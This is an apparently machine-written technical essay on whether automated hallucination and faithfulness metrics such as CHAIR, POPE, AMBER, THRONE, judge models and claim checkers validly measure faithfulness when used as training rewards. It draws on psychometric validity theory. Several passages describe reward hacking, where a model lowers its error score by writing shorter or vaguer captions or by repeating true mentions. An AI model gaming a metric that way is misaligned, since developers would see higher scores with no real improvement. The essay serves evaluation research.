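# Construct validity of automated faithfulness metrics used as training targets

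## What faithfulness scores are and what validity means

An automated faithfulness metric is a program that scores how well an input supports the text a model has written about it. The input may be an image, a source document, or a set of retrieved passages. Developers first used these scores to compare models on the same inputs, preferring the one that made fewer unsupported statements. Many now also use them in training, rewarding a model more for higher scores. Whether this is sensible depends on whether the score measures faithfulness. Psychologists have debated the same question about their own tests since the 1950s, using the term construct validity.

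### Four properties of a text

Two surveys of the field give examples of the kind of error at issue. In *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a model's caption for a photograph mentions "some benches and a fence" and "some clouds", none of which are in the photograph. The caption also wrongly describes some blossoms as pink and misstates the relation between the figures in the scene. In *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a model summarises a short passage about the Nile. According to the passage, the river rises in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but the summary places its origin in "the mountain ranges of central Africa".

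Faithfulness is the degree to which the input supports a text's content. The benches and the mountain ranges are unfaithful because nothing in the photograph or the passage supports them. Factuality is the degree to which the content is true of the world, whatever the input said. If the summary had added that the Nile crosses Egypt, which is true but not in the passage, it would have made a faithfulness error but not a factuality error. The reverse happens when a summary repeats a mistake in the passage. People use "hallucination" for both kinds of error, so anyone reading a hallucination score needs to know which kind it counts.

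Coverage, also known as recall, is the share of the input's content that the text mentions. The Nile summary leaves out that the river flows north and that people traditionally consider it the longest in the world. A caption that read "an outdoor scene" would contain no faithfulness error but give the reader almost no information. Bai and colleagues list missing objects as one of two typical failures in image description. They explain that research on object hallucination has mostly set omissions aside because people mind invented objects more, citing the LSMDC film-description challenge, where correctness mattered more to the human judges than specificity. This is a fair reason to weight errors above omissions when comparing finished captions, but a much weaker reason to leave coverage out of a reward, since a model can cut its errors simply by writing less.

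Relevance is whether the content addresses what the user asked for. Huang and colleagues describe a model that is asked to translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish and instead replies that the capital is Paris. The reply is true but irrelevant, and they classify it as a faithfulness error because it is inconsistent with the instruction. They also count internal contradictions as faithfulness errors, such as a solution that goes from 2x = 8 to x = 3. Their definition of faithfulness is broader than support by the input, so two papers that both report "faithfulness" may have measured different things.

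### Two families of metric

Object-list metrics use a fixed vocabulary of object names and their synonyms, and a record of which of those objects each test image contains. A program searches the caption for words in the vocabulary and counts an error wherever the object is missing from the record. CHAIR, a metric for image captions, is the best-known example. The method takes little computation, it gives the same result every time, and anyone can trace a score back to the words that produced it. In the caption above, it would count the benches as an error if "bench" is in the vocabulary, and the clouds and the fence only if whoever drew up the list thought to include them. It would miss the pink blossoms and the misplaced figures, because a list of objects has no entries for colour or position.

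Judge models and claim checkers use a language model to read the text. A judge model receives the input and the text and returns a score or a label. A claim checker first splits the text into separate claims, then labels each one as supported or unsupported by the evidence. The Nile summary yields two claims, one about the mountains and one about the Mediterranean, and a working checker will reject the first and accept the second. In principle, these methods can handle anything that language can express, including colours and relations. However, the score then depends on how a second model interprets the text. If that model learned in training that the Nile crosses Egypt, it may label that claim as supported even though the passage does not mention it.

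### What makes a score valid

In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association had to decide what evidence a publisher should gather before releasing a test. It recognised predictive and concurrent validity, which are correlations with an outside criterion measured later or at the same time, and content validity, which depends on whether the test items sample the right domain. It also added construct validity. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as an attribute that the tester supposes people have and expects to show up in their scores. Nobody observes this attribute directly, and construct validation is needed whenever no available criterion is good enough to stand in for it.

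For faithfulness, the obvious criterion is a human reader's label, and in practice there is seldom anything better. But the label is itself a measurement and can be wrong, as when an annotator skims a caption and misses the fence. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychologist testing whether counting the dots in a drawing test indicates compulsive rigidity, with a psychiatrist's ratings as the standard. One patient counts no dots, yet the psychiatrist rates him rigid, partly because he leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. That may be no better a sample of rigidity than counting dots.

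Researchers could also one day trust a claim checker over the annotators whose judgments were first used to validate it, but only with the kind of evidence that supported thermometers. People first trusted early thermometers because the readings agreed with the human sense of warmth. They later trusted the readings over that sense because the readings were repeatable and fitted a growing body of physical law.

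Cronbach and Meehl replace a single criterion with a web of predictions called a nomological network, the interlocking laws that tie a construct to observable quantities and to other constructs. Their example is an imaginary test of proneness to anxiety. The test correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with the loss of intellectual efficiency under painful electric shock and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. It hardly correlates with social class or vocational aim. Those near-zero results matter as much as the high ones, because they count against the alternative interpretation that the test measures academic aspiration. A faithfulness score can have a similar network. The score should get worse when someone swaps the photograph for an unrelated one but keeps the caption, and worse again with each false object that an experimenter adds to the caption. Paraphrasing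 the caption without changing its content should not change the score.

Cronbach and Meehl treat validity as a matter of degree and show how to put rough bounds on it. Suppose we define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 0.40², or 16 percent, of the creativity test's reliable variance has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, then 0.60², or 36 percent, is a tentative lower bound on the share that reflects creativity. That share therefore seems to lie between 36 and 84 percent. The same calculation works for a hallucination score and caption length only if faithfulness is unrelated to length. If models make more errors towards the end of a long caption, part of the correlation between score and length reflects faithfulness,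 and the calculation overstates how much of the score's variance is unrelated to faithfulness.

None of this will persuade someone who defines the construct differently. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean only overt assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test is valid will convince the first that it is not. Similarly, in the Egypt example, a developer who considers true additions harmless and an auditor who counts them as errors can draw opposite conclusions from the same validation study.

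Later theorists combined the separate kinds of validity into one. The most influential was the psychologist Samuel Messick, whose main statement is a 1989 handbook chapter. His *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) describes two threats that operate in every assessment. In construct underrepresentation, the measure misses part of the construct, as an object list misses colours and relations. In construct-irrelevant variance, the score changes with something outside the construct, such as length or a judge model's bias toward certain prose styles.

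Irrelevant variance can lower or raise a score. Messick calls the first case irrelevant difficulty, as when a history test penalizes slow readers, and the second irrelevant easiness, as when clues in the format let people answer correctly without the ability being tested. Captions face irrelevant difficulty when the synonym table assigns a correct word to the wrong object, and irrelevant easiness when they use only vague nouns that the vocabulary does not contain.

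Messick acknowledges that what counts as irrelevant is open to dispute. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas might contaminate a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs to the broader construct that American mathematics teachers call mathematical power. Hedging raises the same difficulty for hallucination metrics. If "possibly a bench" scores better than "a bench", someone has to decide whether being open about doubt is part of faithfulness before calling the difference an artefact. Messick also counts the intended and unintended consequences of using a score as evidence about what the score means. For a metric used as a reward, those consequences include what the trained model writes.

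The measurement theorist Michael Kane turned these ideas into a procedure. On his account, validity belongs to a particular interpretation or use of a score, so the same score can be valid for one use and invalid for another. Whoever proposes a use writes out the inferences that lead from the score to the decision, then tests each one. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies this approach to machine-learning benchmarks and adds Kane's warning that more general conclusions need stronger conditions, which take more evidence to support.

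For a hallucination metric, the chain might have four steps. First, the program has marked the right words as errors in 500 captions. Second, the error rate in those captions is close to the rate on other photographs of the same sort. Third, a model that makes fewer errors of the counted kind also makes fewer unsupported statements of every kind. Fourth, the developer should therefore release model A rather than model B. Close agreement between the program and human annotators about which words are errors would support the first step but not the third, which generalizes from listed objects to all statements. If the third step is wrong, the case for releasing model A fails.

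Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, object to this whole line of development. They argue that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. They treat everything else as a matter of how to find out whether a test is valid. The objection has force because a dense network of correlations can arise without the right cause. For example, two hallucination scores may rise and fall together because both respond to length. The definition also makes the attribute's existence the first question. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, puts that question to psychologists who give personality inventories to language models. A model may endorse "I worry about the future", and its answers may have excellent statistical properties, even if the model has no anxiety for the score to measure.

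The question of whether the attribute exists is easier to answer for faithfulness than for anxiety, because faithfulness is a relation between a text and an input, and the benches are either in the photograph or not. The question gets harder when people treat faithfulness as a trait of a model. Errors about objects, colours and relations may come from separate weaknesses, in which case the single score does not measure any one attribute.

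The causal condition also suggests an experiment in which we edit one thing in the text, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the score changes. Deleting the benches from the caption improves an object-list score, as it should. Correcting the relation between the figures makes the caption more faithful but leaves the score unchanged. By the standard of Borsboom and his co-authors, an object list may therefore be a valid measure of faithfulness about listed objects, but not of faithfulness in general. Editing experiments take little effort, so it makes sense to run them before computing any correlations. They do not replace Kane's chain of inferences, because a score that responds properly to a deleted bench may also respond to many other things.

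Machine-learning practice falls well short of any of these standards. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 78.2 percent defined what they set out to measure, though the reviewers judged 47.8 percent of the definitions contested. Only 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Some evidence of construct validity accompanied 53.4 percent, but this could be as little as a statement that the design captured users' intentions better. The figures are approximate, since agreement on the 46 papers reviewed twice averaged 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. More recently, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* has begun to address part of this shortfall.

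That 2026 study covers 56 benchmarks and uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, to check whether two benchmarks with the same label measure the same trait.

### How a score enters training

A faithfulness metric becomes a target metric when developers use its score to shape a model. Two of the three main ways to do this are direct preference optimisation (DPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In DPO, a model writes two answers to the same input, the higher-scoring answer becomes the preferred one, and training raises its probability relative to the other. GRPO is a form of on-policy reinforcement learning, which means that the model in training (the policy) learns from answers it has just written. The model writes a group of answers to each input, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely.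 The model then writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

In checkpoint selection, developers save copies of the model during training and keep the one that scores best. The model doesn't learn from the score, but the choice still favours whatever raises it, by luck or otherwise. Bean and colleagues describe the same effect across a whole research field, which can overfit to a popular benchmark after years of picking methods by their results on it.

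Reinforcement learning often includes a brake, the KL penalty. It subtracts from the reward a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training:

objective = average score − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. DPO builds the same penalty into its loss function. The penalty depends only on how far the policy moves, so it treats a shift towards vagueness the same as an equally large shift towards accuracy.

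Most validation evidence for faithfulness metrics comes from comparing models that were not trained on those metrics. Using a metric as a training target is a new use, which on Kane's account needs its own argument. Training also changes the respondent, here the model being scored, and Lin points out that a change of respondent changes what a score could mean. Coaching pupils for tests raises a milder version of this problem. Cronbach and Meehl cite a distinction by the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen. If coaching improves a pupil's intellectual work in school and the test score rises with it, the test is valid as a measure of that work, but if coaching improves only the test-taking, a test that responds to it has poor validity. Training on a metric is like coaching over thousands of steps, and it leaves room for reward hacking, in which the reward rises without any improvement in what it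 was supposed to measure. Evidence gathered for ranking models may therefore not hold when a model is trained on the score.

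## Inspecting metrics built on a fixed list of objects

A score is worth checking before it is used as a reward, by reading the code that computes it and scoring a few captions by hand. This is easy with object-list metrics. CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) was one of the first such metrics, and most later ones borrow from it or try to fix it.

### How CHAIR scores a caption

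The usual caption scores compare a caption's wording with captions that people wrote. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, built CHAIR because those scores did not reliably penalize invented objects. One captioning model, TopDown, scored 107.6 on CIDEr, a wording measure, after ordinary training and 117.2 after reinforcement learning on CIDEr itself. The share of its captions with an invented object also rose, from 8.4 to 13.6 percent.

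CHAIR's vocabulary is the 80 object classes of MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which annotators outlined the objects of each class. Each class has a list of synonyms, so "policeman", "bride" and "shopper" all count as a person. The program splits a caption into words, turns plurals into singulars and looks up each word in these lists. It treats some pairs of words as a unit, so "hot dog" doesn't count as a dog, and "baby elephant" counts as an elephant but not as a person.

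The record of true objects combines the objects that annotators outlined in the photograph with those mentioned in captions people wrote for it, which the program finds using the same synonym list. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using either source alone made the hallucination rate too high, because annotators outlined dining tables but not coffee tables, which people also call "tables", and caption writers leave out many plainly visible objects.

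The program then computes two scores, and lower is better for both:

CHAIRi = mentions of listed objects that are not in the record ÷ all mentions of listed objects

CHAIRs = captions with at least one such false mention ÷ all captions

The formulas don't specify how to count repeated mentions or combine scores across captions. The code Rohrbach and colleagues released counts every mention, so a caption that names the same dog three times adds three to the denominator. For a set of captions, it pools all the mentions before dividing. If one caption has one false mention out of two and another has none out of eight, pooling gives 0.10, while averaging the two captions' scores gives 0.25. According to Kaul, Li and colleagues (2024) in *THRONE*, published CHAIRi figures are typically averages over captions, so anyone comparing two papers needs to know which version each one used.

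The code also gives a caption with no listed words a CHAIRi of 0, the best possible score. Kaul and colleagues point out that a model could name one object correctly in the whole test, write "A natural scene" for every other photograph, and score perfectly.

### One caption scored by hand

Suppose a photograph shows a man, a bench, a dog and a bicycle, and nothing else on the list. A model writes, "A man sits on a bench near a dog, a bicycle and an umbrella." The program finds five listed objects in the caption, and only the umbrella is missing from the record. CHAIRi is therefore 1/5, or 0.20, and the caption counts as having an error for CHAIRs. Each of the three edits below brings both scores to 0.

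| Caption | Listed mentions | CHAIRi | False objects, listed or not | True objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 0.20 | 1 | 4 of 4 |
| Umbrella deleted | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 of 4 |
| "A man sits on a bench." | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 4 |
| Umbrella replaced by "a fountain" | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 of 4 |

Deleting the umbrella is the only change that clearly improves the caption. The short caption is also completely faithful, so its score is correct as a measure of faithfulness, but it leaves out the dog and the bicycle. The fountain caption is just as unfaithful as the original. It scores 0 because "fountain" is not in the released synonym list, so the program neither counts it as an error nor includes it in the total.

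A model can also lower CHAIRi without removing the invented umbrella. Adding "The man is looking at the dog" contributes two more true mentions, so CHAIRi falls from 1/5 to 1/7, or about 0.14. CHAIRs stays at 1 because the caption still contains an error. But CHAIRs is always 0 or 1 for a single caption, so it cannot distinguish one invented object from six.

### Where string matching goes wrong

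The count misses the fountain error, but string matching also produces false alarms because the program ignores the context of words. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) used CHAIR to label captions in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* and described several such cases. If a caption calls an empty park "a great place for people to enjoy a sunny afternoon", the program counts the people as an invented object. It also counts a cat as invented if a caption quotes the words "cat in the house" from someone's shirt. Two of the models they tested seemed to invent oranges often, but the team found that the captions were using "orange" as a colour and dropped the word from its main analyses.

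They also point out that if a photograph has one person on the left and the caption adds a second on the right, CHAIR misses the error because the record lists only which classes are present, not how many of each.

The released synonym list has more problems of both kinds. It counts "pitcher" as a person, which is right for a baseball player but wrong for a jug. It also counts "notebook" as a laptop, even when the notebook is paper, and "street light" as a traffic light. If a photograph has no recorded traffic light, the metric marks a correct mention of a street light as an error. The list also treats "goat" as a synonym for sheep and "buffalo" as a synonym for cow, so the metric misses the error when a model calls a sheep a goat.

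Some of these mistakes also enter the record of true objects, because the program searches the human captions in the same way. If a person captioned a photograph "an orange cat", the program adds the fruit to that photograph's true objects. If a model's caption then wrongly mentions an orange, the metric doesn't count it as an error.

Secondhand accounts of CHAIR do not always match its released code. Kaul and colleagues say that CHAIR would wrongly count "toilet seat" as a chair, but the released code has a rule that prevents this. They also show CHAIR flagging "customers" and "shoppers" in a description of a fruit shop, although the released list includes "shopper" but not "customer". Other teams may well have used modified versions, so an auditor needs the exact code and list behind a reported score.

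Even with perfect matching, CHAIR would miss errors in the number and location of objects, as well as in their colours and relations, because it checks only the type of object, for 80 types. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) includes errors of type, number and location among object-level errors. Yet the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists CHAIR under "Robustness and Explainability" and describes it as a direct measure of output reliability, which is much broader than what CHAIR counts.

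### Yes-or-no questions and their labels

One way to avoid string matching is to ask the model about objects directly instead of checking its captions. Li, Du and colleagues (2023) did this in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, partly because CHAIR scores changed with the wording of the prompt. When they asked the model LLaVA for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption", its CHAIRi rose from 10.5 to 18.8 percent and its captions became about 40 percent longer.

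Their benchmark, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), consists of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The common version uses 500 MSCOCO photographs and asks six questions about each, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. There are three ways to choose the absent objects, and each gives its own set of 3,000 questions:

- Random sampling picks any classes that the annotators did not mark in the photograph.
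- Popular sampling picks the unmarked classes that are most frequent in the whole data set.
- Adversarial sampling picks the unmarked classes that most often appear alongside the objects in the photograph, such as a mouse when there is a laptop and a keyboard.

The main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of present objects to which it answers "yes"):

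F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A model that always answers "yes" without looking at the picture has a precision of 50 percent and a recall of 100 percent, which gives an F1 of 67 percent. On POPE's random set, MultiModal-GPT, a 2023 model, came close to this, with a recall of 100 percent, an accuracy of 50.03 percent and an F1 of 66.68 percent. POPE results should therefore include the share of "yes" answers alongside the F1, as those of Li and colleagues do.

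The even split between present and absent objects also inflates models' precision. Suppose a photograph contains four of the 80 classes, and a model recognises every object present but wrongly answers "yes" for 5 percent of absent ones. If it is asked about three present and three absent objects, its expected precision is about 95 percent. If it is asked about all 80 classes, it would give four right "yes" answers and about four wrong ones, for a precision near 51 percent. Kaul and colleagues ran this test on all classes, which they call POPE-Complete, on 11 models. The precision of LLaVA-v1.5 fell from 81.9 to 58.7 percent, and that of the older LLaVA-v1.3 from 58.0 to 7.7 percent.

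POPE avoids the errors of string matching but relies on MSCOCO's labels. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people relabel the objects in all 500 photographs by consensus, with "ambiguous" as a third option.

| Original label | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| "No" | 1.7% | 4.3% |

The wrong "yes" labels mostly came from similar or related objects, such as a mouse and keyboard labelled as a laptop, or parsley labelled as broccoli. The wrong "no" labels came from objects that are easy to miss, including people behind glass and a thin strip of carrot in coleslaw. Ambiguous cases depended on definitions, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear. CHAIR uses the same annotations, so it would also fail to flag an invented laptop in the keyboard photograph.

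Since most of the wrong labels were "yes", they favoured models that often answer "yes". With the original labels, InternVL2.5-26B ranked first of 17 models by average F1 and answered "yes" to 54 percent of the questions, while the larger InternVL2.5-78B ranked twelfth and answered "yes" to 44 percent. After Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous questions, the 26B model fell to tenth and the 78B model rose to second. The original scores all lay between 85.7 and 90.1 percent, so even a few label errors could change the ranking.

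On the random set, the number of recorded false "yes" answers nearly doubled for most models after the correction. About half of these mistakes had counted as correct under the original labels.

Even with perfect labels, POPE would measure only how a model answers questions about objects that someone else has named, whereas in a caption the model chooses which objects to mention. In an example from Kaul and colleagues, LLaVA-v1.5 described a man hanging clothes behind a car without mentioning a traffic light. When they asked whether there was a traffic light in the same image, it wrongly said yes and placed the man near it. A caption metric would miss this error. If a model added a nonexistent umbrella to a caption, POPE would miss it unless someone asked about umbrellas.

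### What later benchmarks repair

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, kept the counting method but collected new data. Many models had trained on MSCOCO, which can inflate their scores on it, so the team chose 1,004 other images and had annotators mark every visible object, including backgrounds such as carpet and floor. The program extracts the nouns from a model's description, discards those that are not on AMBER's own object list, and computes CHAIR along with three further scores. Hal is the share of descriptions with any false object, and Cog is the share of mentions that match objects the annotators expected models to imagine. Cover measures coverage:

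Cover = true objects mentioned ÷ all annotated objects

Cover distinguishes between two of the edits in the hand-scored example. It stays at 4/4 when only the umbrella is deleted but falls to 2/4 for the short caption. But the combined AMBER Score averages only 1 − CHAIR and the F1 from a set of yes-or-no questions, so a developer who picked checkpoints by that score would give coverage no weight.

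The separate scores can also rank models differently. GPT-4V had a lower CHAIR than Qwen-VL (4.6 against 5.5 percent) but a higher Hal (30.7 against 23.6 percent). It also covered more of the annotated objects (67.1 against 49.4 percent), and a model that mentions more objects has more chances to get one wrong. If each mention has an independent 5 percent chance of being false, a description with five mentions has a 23 percent chance of containing an error, and one with 20 mentions has a 64 percent chance. Hal and CHAIRs therefore both depend on the number of mentions as well as the error rate.

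AMBER tests attributes and relations, but only through yes-or-no questions, and the only relation covered is whether two objects touch. In a written description, a wrong colour does not lower the score, and neither does an invented fountain if "fountain" is not among AMBER's annotated objects.

THRONE replaces string matching with reading. Kaul and colleagues ask a model to describe an image in detail, then ask small language models, for each of the 80 MSCOCO classes, whether the description implies that such an object is in the image. Three models answer three wordings of each question, and the program ignores any case where the nine answers are not unanimous, usually under 4 percent of the total. This handles the imagined visitors to the empty park, and in a human check it roughly halved CHAIR's error rate. The main score combines precision and recall but gives more weight to precision:

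F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall ÷ (0.25 × precision + recall)

THRONE computes this for each class over thousands of images and averages the results, but applying the formula to the hand-scored caption shows which changes it rewards. The original caption has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 1, for a score of 0.83. The short caption has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, which also gives 0.83. Dropping the dog and the bicycle cancels the gain from dropping the umbrella. Deleting only the umbrella raises the score to 1. Replacing the umbrella with a fountain also gives 1, because THRONE still checks only for the listed classes.

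A longer list should catch more hallucinated objects. When Kaul and colleagues moved to Objects365, a data set with a larger vocabulary, class-averaged precision fell for all 11 models, for instance from 84.4 to 57.8 percent for LLaVA-Mistral. Part of the drop may have other causes, since most of these models had trained on MSCOCO images but not on Objects365. THRONE's scores also depend on how classes are defined. MSCOCO counts computer monitors as televisions, but THRONE's language models don't, so a model that correctly mentions a monitor gets no credit.

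OpenCHAIR and ALOHa don't use a fixed list. In OpenCHAIR, introduced by Ben-Kish and colleagues in 2024, a language model writes varied captions and an image generator turns them into pictures. To assess a new caption of a picture, a language model checks the objects it mentions against the caption that produced the picture. OpenCHAIR therefore covers many kinds of object that MSCOCO lacks, such as fountains. However, the original caption is an imperfect record of the picture, because the image generator can add things the caption doesn't mention or leave out things it does. Results on generated pictures may also not apply to photographs.

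*ALOHa* (Petryk, Chan and colleagues, 2024) checks captions of real images. A language model extracts the objects from a caption, and the program compares each one with reference objects taken from human captions and an object detector. It scores how similar the words are in meaning, then uses Hungarian matching, an algorithm that pairs the items of two lists so that the total similarity is as high as possible. The fountain would have no close match among the man, the bench, the dog and the bicycle. Petryk and colleagues report that ALOHa found 13.6 percent more of the hallucinated objects than CHAIR on MSCOCO images, and 30.8 percent more on a data set with objects beyond the MSCOCO classes.

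Because ALOHa matches objects by similarity, it may accept a fork when the photograph shows only a knife, since the words are close in meaning. It may also count a real fountain as an error if the detector misses it and the human captions omit it. The short caption also scores well, since every object left in it has a match. Like OpenCHAIR, ALOHa depends on a language model to read the caption.

### Sorting the weaknesses

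The table sorts these weaknesses by Messick's two threats to validity, underrepresentation and irrelevant variance. The entry for coverage depends on the construct, because omissions matter if the score is meant to measure how good a description is, but not if it is meant to measure only faithfulness.

| Weakness | Example | Where it applies | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects outside the list | Invented fountain | CHAIR, POPE, AMBER, THRONE | Underrepresentation |
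| Colours and relations in written text | Pink blossoms | All seven | Underrepresentation |
| Number of objects | Second person on the right | CHAIR, POPE, THRONE; AMBER's written descriptions | Underrepresentation |
| Synonyms that are too broad | Sheep called a goat | CHAIR | Underrepresentation |
| Questions in place of written text | Umbrella nobody asks about | POPE, RePOPE; AMBER for attributes and relations | Underrepresentation |
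| Few absent objects tested | Three per photograph in each set | POPE, RePOPE | Underrepresentation |
| No credit for coverage | "A man sits on a bench." | CHAIR, OpenCHAIR, ALOHa, the combined AMBER Score | Underrepresentation, if the construct is a good description |
| Words read without context | Hypothetical people, quoted cat, "orange" as a colour | CHAIR; AMBER for words on its list | Irrelevant variance |
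| Synonyms that are wrong | Jug counted as a person | CHAIR | Irrelevant variance |
| Repeated true mentions | Naming the man and the dog again | CHAIRi | Irrelevant variance |
| Number of mentions | 5 or 20 chances of an error | CHAIRs, Hal | Irrelevant variance, if the construct is the error rate |
| Readiness to say "yes" | F1 of 0.67 without looking | POPE, RePOPE | Irrelevant variance |
| Wrong or incomplete records | Keyboard labelled as a laptop | CHAIR, POPE; OpenCHAIR and ALOHa through their references | Irrelevant variance |
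| Test images seen in training | MSCOCO photographs | CHAIR, POPE, RePOPE, THRONE | Irrelevant variance |
| Mismatched class definitions | Monitor not read as a television | THRONE | Irrelevant variance |
| Similarity in place of identity | Fork accepted for a knife | ALOHa | Irrelevant variance |
| Errors by the language model that reads the text | Object missed or misread | THRONE, OpenCHAIR, ALOHa | Irrelevant variance |

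## Inspecting metrics built on claim checkers and judge models

Metrics that use a language model to evaluate the text avoid the errors of string matching, but an auditor can't check their scores against a word list. The auditor has to read the prompts, find out what evidence the model is given, and check the rules that turn its labels into a score.

### Entailment classifiers

The simplest design comes from research on summarization. An entailment classifier takes two passages, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. To score a summary, the metric uses the source document as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis. SummaC, which Laban and colleagues introduced in 2022, compares every sentence of the summary with every sentence of the source. Its basic version keeps the highest score for each summary sentence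 and averages those scores.

In the Nile example, the classifier should find that the passage contradicts the claim about the mountain ranges, and should label an added claim about Egypt "neither". These labels closely fit the definition of faithfulness. But a summary sentence that correctly combines facts from two source sentences may not closely match either one, and a sentence with one wrong detail and four right ones still gets a single score. A summary that copies one sentence from the source scores perfectly, because entailment does not measure coverage.

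### Judges that grade a whole answer

A judge model follows written instructions, so it can grade answers to open-ended questions about an image. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen et al., 2023) introduced MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions about photographs, with 12 questions for each of eight types, such as counting, spatial relations and objects that are not in the picture. The team chose questions that one version of LLaVA had answered wrongly, so the scores reflect performance on hard cases rather than typical ones.

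The judge was GPT-4, which could not yet accept images through its public interface. It read a list of object categories in the photograph, an answer written by a person and the model's response, then chose a rating:

| Rating | Informativeness | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Very informative, with good analysis or reasoning | No |
| 5 | Very informative | No |
| 4 | Somewhat informative | No |
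| 3 | Not informative | No |
| 2 | Very informative | Yes |
| 1 | Somewhat informative | Yes |
| 0 | Not informative | Yes |

This scale mixes two constructs, truthfulness and usefulness. A model that gets 6 for half its answers and 0 for the rest averages 3, the same as a model that never makes a false claim but never says anything useful. Sun and colleagues also report the share of answers with a hallucination, which is easier to interpret. In their results, IDEFICS-80B and LLaVA-RLHF-7B both scored 2.05 but hallucinated in 61 and 68 percent of answers respectively.

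They acknowledge that short or evasive answers can score well. If the judge follows the scale, a model that answers every question with "I can't tell from this photograph" should get a 3 each time. The best of the 11 models in their results averaged 2.53.

The worked examples in the judge's prompt add rules that are not in the scale. In one example, the approved answer is a long one about a smokestack that lists sulfur dioxide, carbon monoxide and their effects on health. The photograph shows none of this, so the judge is being taught to accept true background knowledge that a strict definition of faithfulness would exclude. In another example, the claim that a dog on a beach is near the water is rejected because "there is no water in the image". But the judge cannot see the image, and the human answer mentions a beach, a rope and the sky but not water. This encourages the judge to treat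 anything missing from the human answer as absent from the photograph, although the prompt later warns that this answer may be incomplete.

The judge used for MMHal-Bench has also changed. *SHIELD* (2025) rescored both its method and its baseline with a newer GPT-4 because OpenAI had deprecated the original version. *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026) uses the same scale with GPT-4o. A difference between two papers' MMHal-Bench scores may therefore come from the judges rather than the models.

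Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) introduced GAVIE (GPT4-Assisted Visual Instruction Evaluation) in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning*. GAVIE also uses GPT-4 without images, but gives it descriptions and coordinates of regions in the photograph, typically 21 of them, so most images need no human answer. It scores accuracy and relevancy separately from 0 to 10, where relevancy measures whether the response follows the instruction. On instructions that mentioned nonexistent things, LLaVA averaged 2.09 for accuracy and 4.83 for relevancy, a difference that a combined score would hide. The accuracy score still depends on the descriptions, so GPT-4 may score a real object, such as a bucket, as invented if it lies outside the described regions.

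Both teams report that their judges broadly agree with human raters, but that agreement does not clarify what a rating of 3 means.

### Claim checkers and the choice of K

A single grade doesn't show which statement was wrong, so claim checkers label each statement separately. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) applied this approach to biographies. A language model splits a biography into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information. For each fact, a program retrieves passages from Wikipedia and prompts a language model to label the fact true or false.

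SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator; Wei et al., 2024) uses Google Search to cover other subjects. It also rewrites vague claims and tries to discard irrelevant ones. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) changes the first step so that the language model extracts only claims that evidence could plausibly confirm or refute. The program then searches for each claim and gives the verifier up to ten results.

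All three normally measure factuality rather than faithfulness, because the model being scored never receives the evidence. The same pipeline measures faithfulness if the evidence is the document or passages the model had to work from. An auditor therefore has to check where the evidence comes from before interpreting the score.

Suppose a response makes T claims and the evidence supports S of them. Then:

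precision = S ÷ T

recall = min(1, S ÷ K)

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or 0 if S = 0

FActScore uses only precision, while SAFE and VeriScore use F1@K, which combines precision with recall. K is the number of supported claims that a response needs for full recall. If one model answers a question about the Nile with three claims, all supported, and another answers it with 30 claims, of which 24 are supported, the first has higher precision, but the second has a higher F1@K when K is at least 4.

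| Answer | Precision | Recall at K = 20 | F1@20 | F1@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short: 3 of 3 supported | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| Long: 24 of 30 supported | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

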